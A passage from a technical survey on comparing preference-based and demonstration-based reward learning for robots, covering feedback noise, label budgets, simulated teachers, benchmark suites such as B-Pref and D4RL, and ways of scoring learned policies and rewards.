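Descriptions have a large advantage in this setting. Each one gives the average reward for what is nearly a single step, so the reward model doesn't have to infer which of 50 steps accounts for the reward. People would find such averages hard to provide, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions are difficult to collect in practice.

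The researchers then added noise to all six kinds of feedback, using a single parameter to control it. Descriptions were the most robust. Rewards learned from demonstrations started with a lower correlation with the true reward than those learned from ratings and comparisons, but lost less of it. Noise affected the trained agents less predictably, and moderate noise sometimes improved their returns, particularly with corrections. Even without noise, a high correlation with the true reward did not reliably lead to a good policy.

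However, the same noise setting can represent different amounts of human error in comparisons and demonstrations. For comparisons, the noise changed the simulated returns, so it mostly reversed close decisions. For demonstrations, the program altered the states and actions after they were recorded. If a person steered too far, a real recording would show both the mistake and the recovery.

Results with 10,000 items of feedback can't settle which kind is best when feedback is scarce, because two kinds could perform equally well after 10,000 items even if one had been far ahead after 50. A person would need about 14 hours to make 10,000 comparisons at 5 seconds each, and about 56 hours to record 10,000 demonstrations even if each of these short segments took only 20 seconds. Ho and Ermon's demonstrations were about as short as these segments, but they used only 4 to 25 of them on most robots.

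Metz and colleagues also trained on random subsets of the data. Every kind of feedback did worse with fewer items, but comparisons declined relatively little, while ratings and descriptions declined noticeably. This is their most relevant result for small amounts of feedback, but it is tentative because they ran only three seeds per setting. They also still derived the rating scale and the groups from the full dataset, which may have distorted the results for ratings and descriptions.

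### When comparisons narrow the reward further

In theory, comparisons can narrow down the reward further than demonstrations. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, prove this for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. If the teacher prefers trajectory $\tau^+$ to $\tau^-$, the weights $w$ must satisfy

$$w\cdot\big(\Phi(\tau^+)-\Phi(\tau^-)\big)\ge 0$$

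where $\Phi$ is the discounted total of each feature along a trajectory. Every preference rules out the weights that violate this condition. The volume of what remains measures how ambiguous the reward still is.

Suppose a robot can take three routes from the same starting point, with feature totals of (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The true weights are 2 and 1, so the routes are worth 3, 2 and 1. A perfect demonstration of the first route shows that it is at least as good as the other two. Neither weight can then be negative, which leaves a quarter of all directions for $w$. Comparing the second route with the third shows that the first weight is at least as large as the second, which the demonstration could not show. This leaves an eighth of the directions.

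The general proof works the same way. With unlimited comparisons, the teacher can provide every ordering that demonstrations imply and can also rank poor trajectories against one another. Comparisons therefore leave a strictly smaller set of possible rewards than demonstrations do, unless the demonstrations already imply all of those extra rankings.

The result depends heavily on the number and choice of comparisons. In the example, a single comparison leaves half of the directions, so one demonstration is better than one comparison. Two comparisons leave an eighth if they rank the first route above the second and the second above the third. They leave three eighths if they only rank the first and second routes above the third.

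Larian and colleagues also tested budgets of 1 to 20 random queries in a small gridworld with two features. Demonstrations left the smallest set of rewards at every budget. A single demonstration already left only a narrow range of weights, and comparisons took 15 to 20 queries to come close to that. Counted in items, demonstrations were clearly better. At the hypothetical rate of 24 comparisons per demonstration, two minutes of either would leave a similar amount of ambiguity. (Nobody needs two minutes to demonstrate a route through a small grid, so the true rate there would favour demonstrations.)

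The proof also assumes that the teacher makes no mistakes and can compare any two trajectories, even ones with different starting points. In a loop like PEBBLE's, the teacher can compare only what the agent has done so far, which may include nothing good early in training.

A less ambiguous reward does not always lead to better behaviour, either. In the example, the first route scores at least as high as the other two under every reward that remains after the demonstration. Knowing that the second route is better than the third helps only if the first is blocked or the robot has to work somewhere else.

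Larian and colleagues tested this second case on 50 grid layouts containing lava, holding out ten for testing. When a program drew the feedback at random, emergency stops gave better results than comparisons. The simulated teacher tended to stop the robot just before it entered the lava, while random pairs of trajectories rarely differed in how much lava they touched. When a teacher who knew the true reward chose the most informative feedback, demonstrations and comparisons both led to almost perfect behaviour in the new layouts. The chosen comparisons came from 7.5 layouts on average and the demonstrations from 5.5, which would matter if each layout required rearranging a real room. A learner that chooses its own questions should do better than random selection but probably not as well as this teacher, because it doesn't know the true reward.

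### Human error and effort

People may also be more reliable at one kind of feedback than the other. Gaurav Ghosal and colleagues studied this in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types* (2023). They used reward-rational choice, in which a higher coefficient $\beta$ means a more reliable person. Researchers often use the same $\beta$ for every kind of feedback, although steering a robot arm is usually harder than choosing between two videos.

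Suppose two rewards are equally likely, and they disagree about which of two segments is better by one point of return. If the person's true $\beta$ is 1, the answer will be wrong 27% of the time. After a wrong answer, a learner that uses the true $\beta$ will assign 73% probability to the wrong reward. A learner that assumes a $\beta$ of 5 will assign it 99.3%, and will need much stronger evidence to reverse that conclusion than the person's answers justify.

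Ghosal and colleagues found, in simulation and with real people, that estimating $\beta$ separately for each kind of feedback improved the learned reward, and that overestimating $\beta$ could make the reward much worse. They also found that comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when people behaved very suboptimally, even with the same $\beta$ for both. A relative weight measured with expert demonstrations therefore might not apply to beginners.

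INQUIRE, which Tesca Fitzgerald and colleagues published in 2022, selects the most useful kind of feedback as training goes on. It does this by estimating how much information the learner would gain from a demonstration, a preference, a correction or a simple judgement of good or bad. Researchers can also assign a penalty to each kind. In the paper's tests, INQUIRE was more robust across tasks than the existing methods tested.

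Dividing expected information by time shows why the better choice can change. Suppose a first demonstration would provide 12 bits in 120 seconds and a comparison 0.4 bits in 5 seconds. The demonstration is the better choice, at 0.10 bits per second against 0.08. If a second demonstration would then add only 2 bits and a comparison 0.3, the comparison would provide more than three times as much information per second. A fixed exchange rate between demonstrations and comparisons would miss this change. But the calculation depends on how accurately the learner models the person, and someone still has to measure how long each demonstration and comparison takes.

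Time does not measure how tiring the work is. In the user study by Kharyal and colleagues, participants who had rated clips gave an average score of 2.05 out of 7 on a standard workload questionnaire, whose scale starts at 1. The study has no such score for preferences or demonstrations, but they cite a 2024 study by Devin White and colleagues in which people found rating less mentally demanding than comparing. Many experiments could easily give the same questionnaire to people who record demonstrations.

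### Matching labels in Freeform Preference Learning

Even two preference-based methods can be hard to compare if one collects several labels from each pair of videos. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge robot behaviour on separate criteria, such as speed, hygiene or careful handling. For some tasks the researchers chose the criteria in advance, and for others people wrote their own. When the task was putting toast on a plate, 295 pairs of videos produced about 1,480 labels, or five per pair.

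A baseline that asks only which video is better overall would get 295 labels from the same pairs. Torne and colleagues therefore ran this baseline twice, first with as many pairs as their own method and then with about as many labels. Matching the labels took 1,492 overall preferences for the toast task. For folding shorts, they stopped at 1,336 because a full match would have cost too much, though they spent more time collecting those labels than the labels for their own method. The table gives percentage success rates on a real robot arm, with 20 trials per method and task.

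| Task | Overall preferences, same pairs | Overall preferences, more labels | Freeform preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 64 | 77 | 94 |
| Plating toast | 0 | 10 | 70 |
| Folding shorts | 25 | 30 | 55 |
| Putting a cube in a bowl | 43 | 19 | 81 |
| Average | 33 | 34 | 75 |

The two baselines also let us estimate what would happen with equal labelling time. People gave freeform labels about 1.85 times as fast as overall preferences, because they watched each pair once and then answered several questions. At that rate, the 1,480 freeform labels for the toast task took as long as about 800 overall preferences, which is far more than the 295 in the first baseline and far fewer than the 1,492 in the second. Freeform preferences did far better than both baselines, so their lead on this task almost certainly doesn't depend on whether the budget is measured in pairs, labels or minutes.

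The cube task exaggerates the average lead. It tests whether a user can tell the trained robot which of three bowls to use, and a user can't do that with a single score for overall quality. Without this task, the averages are 30%, 39% and 73%, so the additional labels helped the baseline more than the table's last row suggests, but it still scored far lower.

Matching the number of labels made more difference in a simulated task of placing two objects in the right order. The baseline succeeded 73% of the time with the same pairs and 79% with the same number of labels, compared with 84% for freeform preferences. The remaining difference of 5 points could easily be chance, because the experiment used three seeds and the standard errors were 6 points for the 79% figure and 9 points for the 84% figure.

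Two sets with the same number of labels may contain different amounts of information. A person who writes "hygiene" next to a binary judgement also tells the learner that hygiene matters. Label counts also leave out the robot's practice. For the table-setting task, Torne and colleagues used 100 demonstrations and 270 practice runs, and someone presumably had to clear the table after each run.

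## Which benchmark tasks and simulated teachers give a fair test?

Even with matched budgets, a comparison isn't fair if the agent would have learned the task without feedback. This problem is common in the fixed datasets used for offline learning, and researchers took some time to check for it.

### Recordings on which almost any reward works

Shin and colleagues tested 17 datasets from D4RL, the standard collection of offline datasets. They trained an offline algorithm, AWR, on each dataset with the true reward, with a reward of zero at every step, and with a constant reward equal to the dataset's average. On five of the ten HalfCheetah and Hopper datasets, training with the constant average reward led to a higher return than training with the true reward.

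To sort the datasets, they calculated how much performance the agent loses without a real reward:

$$\text{degradation} = 100\% \times \frac{\max\big(G-\max(A,Z,N),\,0\big)}{G-\min(A,Z,N)}$$

$G$ is the score with the true reward, $A$ the score with the average reward and $Z$ the score with zero reward. The paper labels $N$ "random" without defining it. $N$ is almost certainly the score of a policy that picks random actions, because it is −285.8 for every HalfCheetah dataset and learning algorithm, and training on a random reward would give different scores on different datasets.

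In Maze2D-Umaze, the small maze where 15 labels were enough, the agent scored 104.4 with the true reward, 56.5 with the constant reward and 55.0 with zero reward, while the random policy scored 49.5. Replacing the true reward with the constant therefore lost 47.9 of the agent's 54.9-point lead over the random policy, or 87.3%. On HalfCheetah-medium, which contains recordings of a partly trained running robot, the agent scored 4,096.0 with the true reward and 3,984.4 with the constant, while the random policy scored −285.8. The loss was 111.6 of 4,381.8 points, or 2.5%. Shin and colleagues set a threshold of 20%. Only five of the 17 datasets met it, and one of those, HalfCheetah-random, was right at the threshold.

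Scores are commonly reported on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the true reward gets 100, which can make a learned reward look excellent on a task where a constant reward does about as well. On HalfCheetah-medium, a constant reward gets 97.5. The five ways of choosing questions that Shin and colleagues tested scored between 94.4 and 103.0 there, so the lowest did worse than a constant reward. In the small maze, a constant reward gets only 12.8, so a score of 93.5 there requires a good reward.

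A degradation near zero can also mean that the agent failed with every reward. On HalfCheetah's expert recordings, AWR scored 468 with the true reward and 511 with the constant one, which mostly shows that it didn't learn to run with either. BEAR, another offline algorithm, scored 11,329 and 11,269 on the same recordings, which shows that an agent hardly needs a reward to learn from them.

The choice of algorithm can even reverse the verdict on a dataset. HalfCheetah-medium-replay contains the experience that an agent collected while it was learning. Its degradation is 4.6% with AWR and 79.6% with CQL, which scored 5,603 with the true reward and 1,145 with the constant. The two percentages use slightly different formulas, because for CQL the paper divides by the size of $G$ alone. With the first formula, CQL's figure would be 72.9%, so the contrast is real. (Dividing by $G$ goes badly wrong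 when $G$ is near zero. For the algorithm BCQ on HalfCheetah-random, scores of −0.6 and −1.5 turn into a degradation of 133.9%.)

D4RL can still be useful for testing reward learning. In the VOTP comparison, IQL trained with zero reward scored only about half as high on D4RL's locomotion datasets as it did with the true reward. To find out whether a particular dataset is suitable, researchers have to train the policy learner they intend to use on uninformative rewards.

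### The survival instinct

An offline agent can't try an action that nobody recorded, so most offline algorithms are pessimistic, meaning that they penalise unrecorded actions or rule them out. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and Kolobov, 2023) shows that this pessimism gives the agent an incentive to stay within the recorded situations in the long run. In the paper's experiments, offline agents could perform well and behave safely even when trained with a reward that was zero everywhere or the negative of the true reward.

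Suppose a reversed reward lies between −1 and 0 at every recorded step, and the algorithm subtracts 100 points for an unrecorded action. With a discount factor of 0.99, the worst possible total for staying within the recordings is also −100, so the algorithm never gains by leaving them, however low the recorded rewards are.

Staying within the recordings amounts to doing the task only when the recordings are narrow. If every recording shows a robot running, the agent has to run to stay among them. If the recordings show a ball rolling to random places in a maze, as in Maze2D, the agent can stay among them forever and never reach the goal. Li and colleagues prove a general version of this, giving conditions on the data under which every reward in a given class leads to a safe and nearly optimal policy, even if the class doesn't include the true reward.

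This helps people who deploy robots, because a mistake in the reward does less damage, but it makes a benchmark worse at detecting that a method learned a poor reward.

Shin and colleagues describe a second way a policy can do well when trained on an uninformative reward. AWR weights recorded actions by the return that followed them. With zero reward, it becomes behavioural cloning, as IQL does. With a constant positive reward, a hop followed by 200 more steps before a fall has ten times the return of a hop followed by 20, so AWR favours hops that keep the robot upright for longer.

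Their Hopper results fit this explanation. Hopper's episodes end when the robot falls, and the constant reward did better than the zero reward on all five Hopper datasets, for example by 1,193 to 964 on one and by 130 to 29 on another. HalfCheetah's episodes have a fixed length, and there the constant reward did better on three datasets and worse on two. These scores are averages over three seeds, so single differences mean little, but the pattern is a reason to run both rewards. The zero-reward score measures how well copying the data works, and the gap between the two scores measures how much the episode endings help.

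### Building recordings that need a reward

Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, made new datasets to avoid the survival instinct. For the first group, they trained SAC agents on the true reward of eight Meta-World tasks and kept all the agents' experience up to the point where their success rate was near 50%. Because they checked only every 50,000 steps, the final rate ranged from 32% to 78%. These datasets include failures, lucky successes and attempts in between.

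Choi and colleagues built a second group of datasets for three tasks, with 600 trajectories per task. Meta-World's expert controller supplied 50 for the task itself, 50 with the objects in other positions and 100 for a different task. Another 200 came from random actions, and 200 from a policy that acted like the expert half of the time. Choi and colleagues also added noise to every action. These trajectories vary so much that an agent could stay within them and still behave in almost any way.

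They then screened each dataset by training IQL on zero, random and reversed rewards. The table gives success rates in per cent for some of the tasks.

| Dataset | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box close, learning agent | 93.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Dial turn, learning agent | 75.4 | 16.1 | 13.9 | 2.4 |
| Drawer open, learning agent | 100.0 | 25.7 | 22.3 | 0.0 |
| Sweep into, learning agent | 78.8 | 24.7 | 23.4 | 0.1 |
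| Hammer, mixed sources | 65.0 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

Sweeping an object into a hole is the weakest of the 11 tasks. Its degradation is 69% under Shin and colleagues' formula, with the three wrong rewards replacing theirs, which is far above their threshold. Choi and colleagues also made three datasets from the DeepMind Control Suite, which pass just as clearly.

A dataset labelled "Meta-World" in a results table has not necessarily passed such a test. On the four Meta-World tasks in the VOTP comparison, IQL trained with zero reward reached more than two thirds of the success rate it reached with the true reward. Both papers used simulated robot arms from the same collection, but their recordings and IQL settings differed.

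Passing the screen shows that a good reward can help, but it doesn't show that a baseline had a fair chance to learn one. On pressing a button behind a wall, the true reward led to 56.3% success. The plain baseline reached 0.1% with 500 labels and 0.6% with 1,000, both below the 1.7% for zero reward. Much of that failure came from stopping the reward model's training too early. Choi and colleagues trained it for 300 passes over the labels in their main comparison. When they trained it for 5,000 passes, the same 500 labels led to 25.4% success.

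Shin and colleagues instead designed tasks that their recordings never show. In one, a ball has to circle an open maze anticlockwise, although each recording shows it travelling between two random points. In another, a modified CartPole, the pole has to keep spinning. It spun anticlockwise for 72 of 200 steps on average in the random recordings, and for 190 under the policy trained on preferences. Copying the recordings would give about 72, so the reward clearly mattered. The circling task is less useful for comparing methods, because the only measure of success was a person's judgement of the path.

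### What the existing suites can test

B-Pref, by Lee and colleagues, consists of four tasks for agents that learn by practising. In Walker-walk a two-legged body has to walk, and in Quadruped-walk a four-legged one does. In Meta-World's Button Press and Sweep Into, a robot arm has to push a button or sweep an object into a hole. The agent receives joint and object positions, and the true reward gives credit at every step. Lee and colleagues chose this setup because learning from camera images or rare rewards would add difficulties unrelated to preferences. They acknowledge that B-Pref doesn't test whether a learned reward still works when the starting positions or the dynamics change.

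The suite includes no demonstrations, but its tasks have a true reward, so researchers can train an expert on it and record that expert.

Meta-World offers 50 robot-arm tasks, each with a true reward, a separate definition of success and a hand-written expert controller. Simulated teachers base their labels on the true reward, but the final score counts successes, and a higher reward doesn't always mean more successes. On the task with the button behind the wall, policies trained on LiRE's learned rewards succeeded 79.1% of the time, compared with 56.3% for policies trained on the true reward. "Percentage of true-reward performance" is therefore a poor measure on such a task.

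DERAIL, which Pedro Freire, Adam Gleave and colleagues released in 2020, is a set of very small tasks that each isolate one possible fault. In one task, an agent can take a slow, safe path or gamble on a shortcut that may fail. A method that wrongly assumes outcomes are predictable will misinterpret the demonstrations and choose the gamble. In another pair of tasks, the agent may end the episode early, and every step earns +1 in one task and −1 in the other. An algorithm whose learned reward always has the same sign will fail one of the two.

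Freire and colleagues ran preference-based and demonstration-based methods on DERAIL and found that performance depended heavily on implementation details. DERAIL's tasks run quickly, so a researcher can try every baseline on them before spending weeks on a robot, but can't use them to estimate how many labels a walking robot will need.

MAGICAL, by Sam Toyer, Rohin Shah and colleagues (2020), tests what an agent infers from a demonstration. A simple robot pushes coloured shapes around a flat workspace, for instance to gather all the shapes of one colour. People demonstrate each task in one arrangement, and the agent is then tested on versions with different positions, colours, shapes, numbers of objects or dynamics. Toyer and colleagues found that existing imitation methods overfitted badly to the demonstrated arrangement. Standard remedies helped the agents ignore superficial changes in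 appearance but did not help when the new arrangement required different behaviour.

A learned reward ought to help when the test layout changes, because a goal like "gather the red shapes" still applies after the shapes have moved, while a copied sequence of movements doesn't. MAGICAL scores only the result of a run, so a simulated teacher can use that score to rank whole runs but not to judge a two-second segment from the middle. The usual preference-based methods therefore need either whole-run comparisons or a newly written reward.

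| Suite | Preferences from the true reward | Demonstrations | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-Pref | Yes, with six kinds of teacher | Researcher has to train an expert | Label efficiency with practice |
| Meta-World | Yes | Written expert for each task | Robot arms, online or offline |
| DERAIL | Yes | Yes | Finding faults in an implementation |
| MAGICAL | For whole runs | From people | Changed conditions |

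B-Pref's tasks and Meta-World are the practical choices for comparing the two families, since a single true reward can produce both preferences and demonstrations on tasks of realistic difficulty. DERAIL also supplies both and makes a good first check.

### How B-Pref simulates a teacher

An oracle teacher always picks the segment with the higher true return, which no person can do. Lee and colleagues' program can depart from this in five ways. It first checks whether the better of the two segments falls below a threshold, and if so rejects the pair. If the two returns differ by less than another threshold, it calls a tie. Otherwise it chooses segment A with probability

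$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(M_A-M_B)}}, \qquad M=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}r_t$$

and finally reverses its answer with probability $\epsilon$. The coefficient $\beta$ controls how reliably it picks the better segment, and $H$ is the segment's length. When $\gamma$ is below 1, the later steps count for more, as they might for someone who mainly remembers how a clip ended.

The benchmark changes one of these at a time, so a researcher can see what each fault does to an algorithm.

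| Teacher | Setting | Effect on PEBBLE and PrefPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | $\beta=1$ | Often poor performance |
| Mistakes | $\epsilon=0.1$ | Often poor performance |
| Skipping | Rejects pairs of poor segments | Fairly good, and better than the oracle on Quadruped |
| Ties | Calls close pairs equal | Fairly good, and better than the oracle on Quadruped |
| Short-sighted | $\gamma=0.9$ | No conclusion stated |

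With $\gamma=0.9$ and 50 steps, the last ten steps of a segment carry 65% of the weight and the first step only about 0.06%. This teacher makes no random errors, but it consistently gives almost no weight to how a movement began.

The thresholds for skipping and ties grow as the agent improves, because a fixed threshold would be too large early in training or too small later. Each is a tenth of what an average segment from the current agent earns. If a walker earns 400 points in an episode of 1,000 steps, an average 50-step segment is worth 20, so the teacher calls a tie when two segments differ by less than 2. At 900 points per episode, the tie threshold is 4.5.

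The fixed setting $\beta=1$ is harder to defend, because its effect depends on the size of the rewards. Rewards in the DeepMind Control Suite go up to 1 per step, so a 50-step segment can total at most 50. In Meta-World they go up to 10 per step, so a 25-step segment can total at most 250. If two segments differ by 4% of the maximum total, the simulated teacher picks the worse one 12% of the time in the Control Suite but only about once in 22,000 answers in Meta-World. Papers that use this teacher should report the share of wrong labels it gave.

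The random-choice teacher does a lot of harm, which is a little surprising because it behaves exactly as the Bradley-Terry loss assumes. This is probably because its labels contain less information. If two segments differ by 0.5, this teacher chooses the better one 62% of the time, so each label gives only about 0.04 bits of information about which is better. An algorithm would need many more labels to learn the same thing.

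Lee and colleagues tried to reduce the effect of wrong labels by training PEBBLE on softened labels, 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 1 and 0. This barely helped on the walker task with a teacher that made mistakes.

The teacher's rule for ties can also favour one method over another, so a comparison that uses only one rule may have a different winner under another. Choi and colleagues' teacher called segments equal if their returns differed by less than 12.5 out of a possible 250. LiRE performed better with a smaller threshold. When they doubled the threshold on one button-pressing task, LiRE did only about as well as independent pairs with the same loss. This is probably because LiRE gets its extra training pairs from a long ranking, and every tie shortens the ranking. PEBBLE, however, did better with ties on the four-legged robot.

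### How well the program stands in for people

The most direct evidence comes from Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning? It's Complicated*. They compared labels from a crowd of people with the usual simulated labels on three DeepMind Control Suite tasks (standing, walking and running). In some circumstances the simulated labels were a good substitute. Policies trained on the two kinds of label could be similar even when the labels often disagreed, which is plausible if most disagreements concerned pairs whose two options were nearly equal in value.

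Policies trained on human labels did better early in training but worse at the end than policies trained on simulated labels. This may be because people recognise a promising attempt before it earns much reward. Later, two clips of competent walking may differ too little for a person to see, but a program can still calculate the difference. In an early example, Christiano and colleagues found that human labels worked better than simulated ones on the four-legged Ant, apparently because they had told people to prefer a robot that was standing upright, and this hint helped it learn.

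If this pattern holds generally, a simulated teacher makes the end of training look easier than it is. Methods that save labels by asking about finer and finer differences would benefit most from a simulated teacher, and might perform worse than expected with real people. Metcalf and colleagues also found that training only on pairs where people agreed strongly did not meaningfully improve policies, so discarding disputed labels does not solve the problem.

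Shin and colleagues' six-person study allows a rough check of the total effect. In the larger maze, with 15 random pairs, human labels led to an average score of 83.5 and simulated labels to 71.6, on a scale where the true reward gives 100. With 15 pairs chosen by disagreement, human labels led to 80.7 and simulated labels to 86.4. The human scores are converted here from raw scores. Human labels were at least not much worse than simulated ones. However, the human pairs came from pools of only 100 per person, while the simulated teacher's pairs came from the whole dataset. Reaching a point in a maze is also easy to judge.

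Labels from a paper's own authors are weaker evidence, because someone who designed the method knows what a useful answer looks like. In the LiRE paper, one author supplied 200 labels for each method on a button-pressing task. The plain baseline then succeeded 38.0% of the time, compared with 9.6% from 500 simulated labels in the main experiments. The difference may also come from the recordings, because the author labelled a new set, and Choi and colleagues report no results on it for simulated labels or the true reward.

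Uni-RLHF (Yifu Yuan, Jianye Hao and colleagues, 2024) is the largest attempt to replace simulated teachers with people. It combines a labelling platform, crowd-sourced feedback for more than 30 tasks, and implementations of offline baselines. It reports that policies trained on the crowd's labels were competitive with policies trained on well-designed manual rewards. Many of the recorded trajectories come from D4RL, though, so some of the policies might have done nearly as well with a constant reward. The stored labels are most useful on datasets where an uninformative reward fails. They can't be used to test a method such as LiRE, which needs answers to its own queries.

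Most new papers still mix human and simulated teachers without separating their effects. The VOTP comparison, for instance, used human labels for one Hopper dataset and simulated labels elsewhere. If a method does worse on that dataset, the cause may be the human labels or the Hopper task. Also labelling the same Hopper pairs with the simulated teacher would have separated these explanations without more human labels.

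Simulated teachers are still good enough for developing methods and running ablations, where every variant gets the same labels. They are less reliable for predicting how many labels a person would need to give, and least reliable when the competing method learns from demonstrations.

### Demonstrations have to match the labels

A simulated teacher is unrealistic because it never gets tired or misreads a clip. Demonstrations from an agent trained on the true reward are just as unrealistic. The agent doesn't pause, repeats nearly the same movement each time, and may exploit quirks of the reward that no person would think of. Orsini and colleagues found that the ranking of imitation methods can change when people provide the demonstrations.

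It is unfair to compare a method that learns from an oracle teacher's labels with one that learns from recordings of beginners steering a robot arm, because the oracle knows the true reward exactly. Comparing machine demonstrations with human labels is unfair in the other direction. Robomimic's human recordings are a good test of imitation, but comparing them with simulated preferences also measures the difference between a person and a program.

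Generating both the demonstrations and the preferences by machine is better, but doesn't guarantee that they match. Meta-World's expert controllers are hand-written scripts that weren't trained to maximise the reward. A script may close a box reliably and still earn a lower return than a trained agent that moves faster. The simulated teacher would then prefer behaviour that the demonstrations don't show, and the two methods would learn different goals. Scoring the demonstrations with the true reward takes a few seconds and shows whether this has happened.

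Preferences and demonstrations should also have comparable flaws. Researchers often make 10% of the preference labels wrong but leave the demonstrations perfect. Demonstrations have no exact equivalent of a wrong label, but a researcher can record a partly trained agent that earns, say, 80% of the expert's return, or replace some of its actions with random ones. Researchers should then report results for perfect and flawed feedback side by side. If a demonstration-based method wins with perfect feedback but loses with flawed feedback, its lead depends on having an expert.

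### A setup that both families can share

B-Pref's four tasks are a sensible starting point for agents that practise. Their episodes have a fixed length, so neither family of methods can gain an advantage because the sign of its learned reward encourages the agent to end episodes early or prolong them.

Researchers first train SAC on each task's true reward. This run serves as the true-reward reference and supplies the demonstrations. The simulated teacher uses the same reward to generate preferences. The preferences and demonstrations therefore reflect the same goal, and researchers can check that the demonstrations earn a high return under that reward.

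Before comparing methods, the researcher trains the same SAC agent separately on a zero, a constant and a random reward, with the same label-free exploration the real methods will get. If the agent performs nearly as well on one of these as it does when trained on the true reward, the researcher has to drop the task. Running each baseline on DERAIL at this stage would catch coding errors that might otherwise be mistaken for weaknesses of the method.

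SAC trains on both kinds of reward with the same network sizes, number of environment steps and initial exploration phase, so the two families differ only in how they learn the reward, from preference labels as in PEBBLE or with a discriminator as in GAIL. Both need the exploration phase because PEBBLE normally includes it and would otherwise have a head start over adversarial imitation, which normally doesn't. Behavioural cloning is also included as the baseline that needs no environment interaction.

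Experimenters can set budgets in minutes. Using the previous section's hypothetical times of five seconds per comparison and two minutes per demonstration, ten minutes would allow 120 labels or five demonstrations, and 40 minutes would allow 480 labels or 20 demonstrations. The 480 labels are close to the smallest budget that Lee and colleagues used for the walker. Measured times for the task are better than these hypothetical ones when they are available.

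For the final score, every policy runs without further learning from the same list of starting positions, none of which appeared in training. The score is the true return on the walking tasks and the success rate on the arm tasks. Following an idea from MAGICAL, a second list has changed conditions, such as a heavier leg or a button in a new place. It's also worth training a new SAC agent on each learned reward under these conditions, since the reward may still work there even if the original policy doesn't.

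An offline version needs more care because demonstrations are themselves recorded data. If the demonstration method receives five expert runs that the preference method never sees, it has better data as well as different feedback. Choi and colleagues' mixed datasets can avoid this problem. Each contains 600 trajectories, 50 of which show the expert doing the task, and both methods get all 600. The demonstration method is also told which five of the 50 to treat as good examples, while the preference method gets labels on pairs drawn from the whole set. Each learned reward then scores every recorded step, and IQL trains on the scored data.

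A simple discriminator would treat the 45 unmarked expert runs as bad behaviour, so the demonstration-based method needs to allow for good examples among the unlabelled runs. IQL with zero reward shows how well copying the whole collection works, and it succeeded only 2% to 5% of the time on these datasets. To measure what the demonstrations achieve without a reward, the comparison can include a policy cloned from only the five marked runs.

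A smaller study with people can check the result. The same people would compare clips and record demonstrations on one arm task. Half would start with the comparisons and half with the demonstrations, so that practice at one doesn't always help the other. The simulated teacher would label the same pairs of clips, and the trained expert would record the same number of demonstrations from the same starting positions. Comparing the human and machine runs would show whether preference methods or demonstration methods lose more performance when people replace the simulated teacher and the trained expert.

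## How is an improvement measured?

An improvement can be a policy that does the task better or a learned reward that is closer to what the teacher wanted. Neither guarantees the other. An agent can succeed with a poor reward if its recordings contain little except good behaviour, and an agent with a good reward still fails if its reinforcement-learning algorithm can't learn the task. A score for the policy is enough for a team that needs one robot to do one job, but a team that wants to reuse the reward, on another robot or with a better algorithm, also needs a score for the reward.

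### Scores for the policy

The most direct score is the average true return. Researchers run the finished policy for a number of episodes and add up the true reward, which they hid during training. However, the scale of returns differs between tasks. A return of 900 is excellent for a walker in the DeepMind Control Suite, where the maximum is 1,000, but poor for HalfCheetah, where good agents score several thousand. An average over both tasks would mostly reflect HalfCheetah. A success rate, the share of episodes in which the agent completes the task, has the same scale for every task.

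Normalised return also gives tasks a common scale. Lee and colleagues' B-Pref ratio divides a method's return by that of the true-reward reference. This works on their walking tasks, where returns are never negative. But many other tasks penalise the agent for each step or for its distance from a goal, so even good returns are negative. If the true-reward reference has a return of −20 and a new method has a return of −40, the ratio is 2.0, and the worse policy looks twice as good. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) reports a maze task in which agents trained on the true reward averaged −5.19 and agents trained on a deliberately misleading one averaged −30.4. The ratio would give the misleading reward a score of 5.9.

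A safer scale has two fixed points, a random policy at 0 and the true-reward reference at 1:

$$\text{score} = \frac{G_{\text{method}} - G_{\text{random}}}{G_{\text{true}} - G_{\text{random}}}$$

If the random policy earns −100, the method −40 and the reference −20, the method scores (−40 + 100)/(−20 + 100), or 0.75. This score also doesn't depend on where the reward's zero is. If every episode lasts 100 steps, adding 1 to each step's reward leaves the best policy unchanged but raises the method's return to 60 and the reference's to 80. B-Pref's ratio then drops from 2.0 to 0.75, while the two-point score stays at 0.75. The two-point score becomes unstable only when the reference barely beats the random policy, and then the task is a poor test anyway.

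*Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025) instead reports the gap to the reference as a percentage of the reference's absolute value. That gives −100% in the example, which at least has the right sign, but it still depends on where zero is. The paper's method, CRED, learns how a delivery robot should trade off different routes. Its gap was 0.70% on unseen grid maps, compared with 4.43% for the best rival, and 0.01% on street maps, compared with 0.33%. The paper presents these results as reductions of 84% and 97%, although the 97% reduction amounts to only a third of a percentage point of return.

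### What a success rate leaves out

Under a success rate, a robot that drops the cup just short of the shelf scores the same as one that never moves. Diaz (2026) argues in *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation* that this wastes much of the data. Diaz compared pairs of systems on the same task instances, mostly language-model agents doing office, programming or text-game tasks. When only success counted, 74.9% of the comparisons were ties, because both systems succeeded or both failed. Counting partial progress reduced the ties to 49.7%, and also counting how soon each system made that progress reduced them to about 35%.

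Diaz proposes three ways of using time. One looks for the highest level of progress that one system reached before the other, and declares that system the winner. Another asks who was first at every level and averages the answers. Suppose robot X collects the first three quarters of the available reward by step 10 and the rest by step 40, while robot Y needs 20 steps and 30 steps. Y wins by the first rule because it finished sooner. X wins by the second, by 0.75 to 0.25. (The third rule compares how long each system took between one level and the next.)

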